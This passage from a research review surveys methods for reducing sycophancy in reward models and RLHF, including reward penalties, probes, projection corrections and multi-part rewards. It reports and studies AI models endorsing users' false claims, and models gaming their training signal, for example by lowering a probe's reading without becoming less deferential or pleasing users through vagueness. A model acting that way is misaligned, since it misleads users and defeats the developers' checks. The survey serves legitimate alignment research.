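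Shapira and colleagues' penalty is the smallest in the sense that it produces the model closest to the one ordinary RLHF would produce, among models that endorse the false claim no more often than the starting model did. This condition limits only the total share of endorsing answers, so the closest model changes that share and nothing else. The penalty does this by subtracting the same amount from the reward for every endorsing answer. A clear endorsing answer still beats a confusing one by the same margin, and the corrections also keep their order. However, the method only prevents an increase, so a model that endorsed the falsehood 20% of the time before training will continue to do so.

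The right penalty depends on the optimisation pressure, β. In the earlier case, corrections earn 1 and most endorsing answers earn 0, but one in twenty earns 3. No penalty is needed at β = 1, but the penalty must be 0.53 at β = 2 and 1.25 at β = 4, even though the average reward favours the correction throughout.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper also describes a single penalty for all prompts with false claims. This keeps the average endorsement rate steady, but the rate on individual prompts can still change. Suppose raters lean 60–40 towards endorsement on half the prompts and 60–40 against it on the other half, β is 4, and the endorsement rate starts at 20% on both halves. A shared penalty of about 0.18 keeps the average at 20%, but endorsement rises to 38% on the first half and falls to 2% on the second.

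### Why the penalty needs the facts

The formula applies the penalty only where the user is wrong, so someone has to know which claims are false. Suppose a user correctly says that antibiotics do nothing for flu. The model confirms this 80% of the time, and raters prefer the confirmation 60% of the time. Ordinary training with β at 4 would raise the rate of confirmation to 95%. If the developer subtracts 0.41 from the reward for all agreement, the rate stays at 80%, and the model still fails to confirm a true claim one time in five.

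The penalty also needs a way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues note that an answer can endorse a claim through selective framing, which is hard to distinguish from neutrality. They add that a model trained against a noisy detector may learn to exploit its errors. They proved their result without training a model on the corrected reward. They think sycophancy is fairly straightforward to reduce with a reliable detector, and that the more important question is whether the other benefits of preference training survive.

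Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had earlier tried a similar penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They built a linear probe to find signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal activity and subtracted its output from the reward. Optimising for this adjusted reward made several open models less sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, the test used best-of-N selection, not reinforcement learning.

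Reinforcement learning can change the answers themselves, which gives a model more chances to lower a probe's reading without becoming less deferential. This seems to have happened in Carneiro's student project, *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?* Adding a probe to the training reward pushed the probe's reading more than one standard deviation below the original model's, but the same answers showed no significant change in deference when a language model graded them. The project covered one model and one task, and Carneiro doesn't conclude that probes are a bad remedy in general.

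### Right and wrong agreement look alike

The main negative result comes from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which tested five public reward models on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests an answer. When the suggestion was wrong and the reward model could otherwise get the question right, the five models sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time.

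The researchers then tried to remove this tendency. Before a reward model gives its score, it represents the conversation as a long list of numbers, h. They averaged these numbers over answers that agreed with the user's suggestion and over answers that disagreed, and took the difference as the "agreement" direction, p (scaled to length 1). The correction removes whatever part of h lies along that direction:

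$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

The table gives simple averages over four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion, before → after | Accepts a right suggestion, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |
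| Average | 44% → 38% | 51% → 27% |

The correction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions by about six points and agreement with correct suggestions by 24 points. The two rates did not both improve in any of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set. In the worst case, AllenAI-Llama-8B on school mathematics, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and agreement with correct ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

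The first column covers questions that the reward model could answer without help, and the second covers questions it had got wrong. The loss in the second column therefore occurs where the user had knowledge the reward model lacked.

The same technique worked well on other biases. AllenAI-Llama-8B had picked long correct answers over wrong ones only 56.2% of the time, and removing a "length" direction raised this to 75.5%. A developer can tell whether an answer is long without knowing whether it is true, but has to know whether the user is right to tell which kind of agreement an answer shows. Fein and colleagues tested whether the reward models represented agreement with a right user separately from agreement with a wrong one by training a simple classifier to distinguish them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.49 and 0.77, whereas classifiers for length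 scored between 0.84 and 1.00.

This result rules out only simple, linear corrections. The reward models had some of the missing information, since they ranked the right answer first when the user gave no opinion. One possible correction is therefore to compare a model's outputs with and without the user's opinion, as two of the newer methods do.

### Separate rewards for resisting pressure and following evidence

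Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, built 800 groups of training examples. Each group has one question and two short texts that support opposite answers. Within a group, the user always asserts the same answer, speaking as a student, a specialist or a Nobel laureate, so the evidence supports the user in half the examples and contradicts them in the other half.

Before training, the model answers each question from each text with no user opinion. These answers serve as reference points, and a separate language model judges whether later answers imply or contradict them. The reward has five parts:

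- *Pressure resistance* rewards an answer that doesn't contradict the reference answer.
- *Context fidelity* rewards an answer that implies the reference answer.
- *Position consistency* applies when the text contradicts the user, and rewards taking the text's side.
- *Agreement suppression* subtracts points for hedging or for restating the user's opinion.
- *Factual correctness* applies only to mathematics and physics.

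Removing one part at a time mostly damaged the behaviour that part was meant to control. Without agreement suppression, for example, the score for hedging and generic agreement rose from 0 to 0.287, while the other scores barely changed.

The clearest evidence comes from an outside test in which users suggest wrong answers without claiming any authority. After training, sycophantic answers fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models tested, for instance from 71.5% to 55.0% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the models still gave in 53% to 64% of the time. On the ELEPHANT benchmark, the method reduced emotional validation and indirectness but not acceptance of the user's framing, which is closer than the other two to endorsing a false belief.

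Mohsin and colleagues partly measured what happens when the user is right. When the evidence supported the user, Llama 3.1 8B kept the position it had taken without pressure in 97.9% of factual cases before training and 98.4% after. On matters of opinion, the rate rose from 94.1% to 97.3%. So there is no sign that the model learned to contradict users whom the evidence supports, although the model counts as keeping its position if its answer merely avoids contradicting the reference.

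None of the five parts checks an answer against an independent answer key. The correctness term uses the same formula as context fidelity, so it also compares the answer with the model's answer without pressure. If that earlier answer was that antibiotics cure flu, the reward will favor repeating the mistake. Half of the texts support the opposite answer, and the model gets a higher reward for following whichever text it is given. Fidelity to evidence therefore leads to correct answers only if someone has chosen sound evidence.

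Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, show what goes wrong when the training data leave out how reliable a source is. They trained a model on two goals, holding its answer under bare pressure and changing it when a source gave testimony, and varied the weight on the second. They then tested it with sources that contradicted its answer:

| Weight on changing the answer | Accepts a reliable source | Rejects an unreliable source |
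|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 30% |
| 1 | 83% | 3% |
| 2 | 97% | 0% |
| Untrained model | 67% | 52% |

No weight made the model good at both. At the higher weights, it accepted claims from all sources more readily and lost some of its original ability to distinguish the two kinds of source.

Yang and Yeung fixed this by changing the data. In the new examples, the source says how often it is right, and the model should switch only if that figure is higher than its confidence in its own answer. A model that is 80% sure should switch for a source that is right 90% of the time but not for one that is right 70% of the time. Trained on such examples, the model made the right decision 84% of the time, up from 64%. On the kinds of source used in the first test, it accepted every reliable one and rejected every unreliable one. But the model relies on the source's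 own figure, not on a separately audited record, so a source that overstates its accuracy could still persuade it. Someone has to supply honest reliability figures, which takes the same kind of knowledge as checking the answers.

### An adjustable penalty in a rubric

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, make the reward for sycophancy visible and then adjust it. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 scoring items and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores each answer on every item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. They set the starting weights by fitting this sum to rankings of answers that a language model made using the constitution as a guide.

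One item measures sycophancy. The grader asks the model the same question again without the user's opinion and checks whether its judgement changes. Praise or agreement alone doesn't count as sycophancy, because it may be deserved.

For one of the three models, Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, meaning its rankings had favored sycophancy even though the constitution discourages it. In an ordinary reward model, this preference would have been hidden in a single score, but here the developers could find the weight and reverse its sign.

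The researchers tested the penalty by having models rate poems, mathematical solutions and arguments from 1 to 5, once after the user said they liked the text and once after the user said they disliked it. They measured sycophancy as the average difference between the two ratings. The penalty substantially reduced this gap in all three models, even on arguments, which the researchers had left out of training. With strong penalties, the gap was smaller than in every existing model in the comparison, but it didn't disappear. The researchers attribute part of the remaining gap to imprecise grading.

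This measure compares two ratings with each other, so a model that gave every text a 3 would have no gap. A model that endorses antibiotics for flu whether or not the user mentions them would also receive no penalty. Because the measure doesn't test agreement with correct users separately, it could penalise a model that changes its judgement after learning from a user who is right.

Gaebler and colleagues applied fairly mild optimization pressure. They chose the highest-scoring answer to each prompt from a fixed set and trained the model to imitate it. They leave open whether the reward would still work under reinforcement learning, where the model could search for answers that the grader wrongly scores highly.

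### Removing a known phrase

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, correct the reward model while it learns. Their method tries to keep as much information as possible about which answer people preferred, and as little as possible about an unwanted feature b:

$$\max\; I(\text{preference};\ \text{prompt and answers}) - \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\ b).$$

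Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In practice, a small classifier predicts which of two answers has the feature from the reward model's internal numbers, and the reward model is trained to make this prediction difficult. The method can handle nonlinear relationships, unlike the correction Fein and colleagues used.

For the sycophancy test, the researchers inserted "Yes, you are right." at the start of some answers in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data. In one version, they altered 40% of the data and put the phrase in the preferred answer 70% of the time. They then added the phrase to the worse answer in test pairs. On these pairs, an ordinary reward model picked the better answer 82.6% of the time, and the corrected model 88.6%. On unaltered pairs, the correction raised accuracy from 84.4% to 87.4%. The corrected model beat the ordinary one on the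 altered pairs in all nine versions of the test.

The experiment added the phrase regardless of what the user had said, so it tested neither false claims nor agreement with correct users. It shows that the method can make a reward model ignore a known phrase, which is closer to correcting for length than to recognising a false statement that agrees with the user.

### When a correction only appears to work

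Removing one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) describes a length penalty that shortened a model's answers as intended but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Training had shifted to other features correlated with reward. A penalty on explicit agreement might similarly teach a model to please users by being vague or omitting inconvenient facts.

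A fixed test set may not reveal the shift. Lamparth and colleagues prove that removing a bias, replacing it with another and overcorrecting for it can all produce the same scores on such a set, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in it. The three outcomes differ in what the model writes after training, so a developer has to check those answers, as when using expert labels to correct a judge.

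### Where ground truth is still necessary

A developer can penalise some behaviour without knowing which answer is correct. If a model changes its answer only because the user claims to be a Nobel laureate, the change is unjustified either way. Comparing answers with and without the user's opinion exposes such changes without the need for an expert, but it can't expose a mistake that the model makes in both cases.

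For those mistakes, the penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose can at least reduce the number of checks. If an expert rules that antibiotics don't cure flu, that ruling applies to every answer that endorses or corrects the claim. Shapira and colleagues used 128 answers per prompt in their experiment, so one check of the claim could replace 128 checks of answers if the agreement detector works. The ruling would also apply when other users make the same claim.

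An automatic fact-checker could replace even that check, but its errors would become errors in the reward. Suppose 1,000 prompts each contain a claim, and the user is right in 800 of them. A checker that recognises 70% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones would penalise agreement on 220 prompts. The user is right in 80 of these, more than a third. The checker would also miss 60 false claims and leave agreement with them unpenalised. Those would probably include the popular misconceptions that raters also accept.
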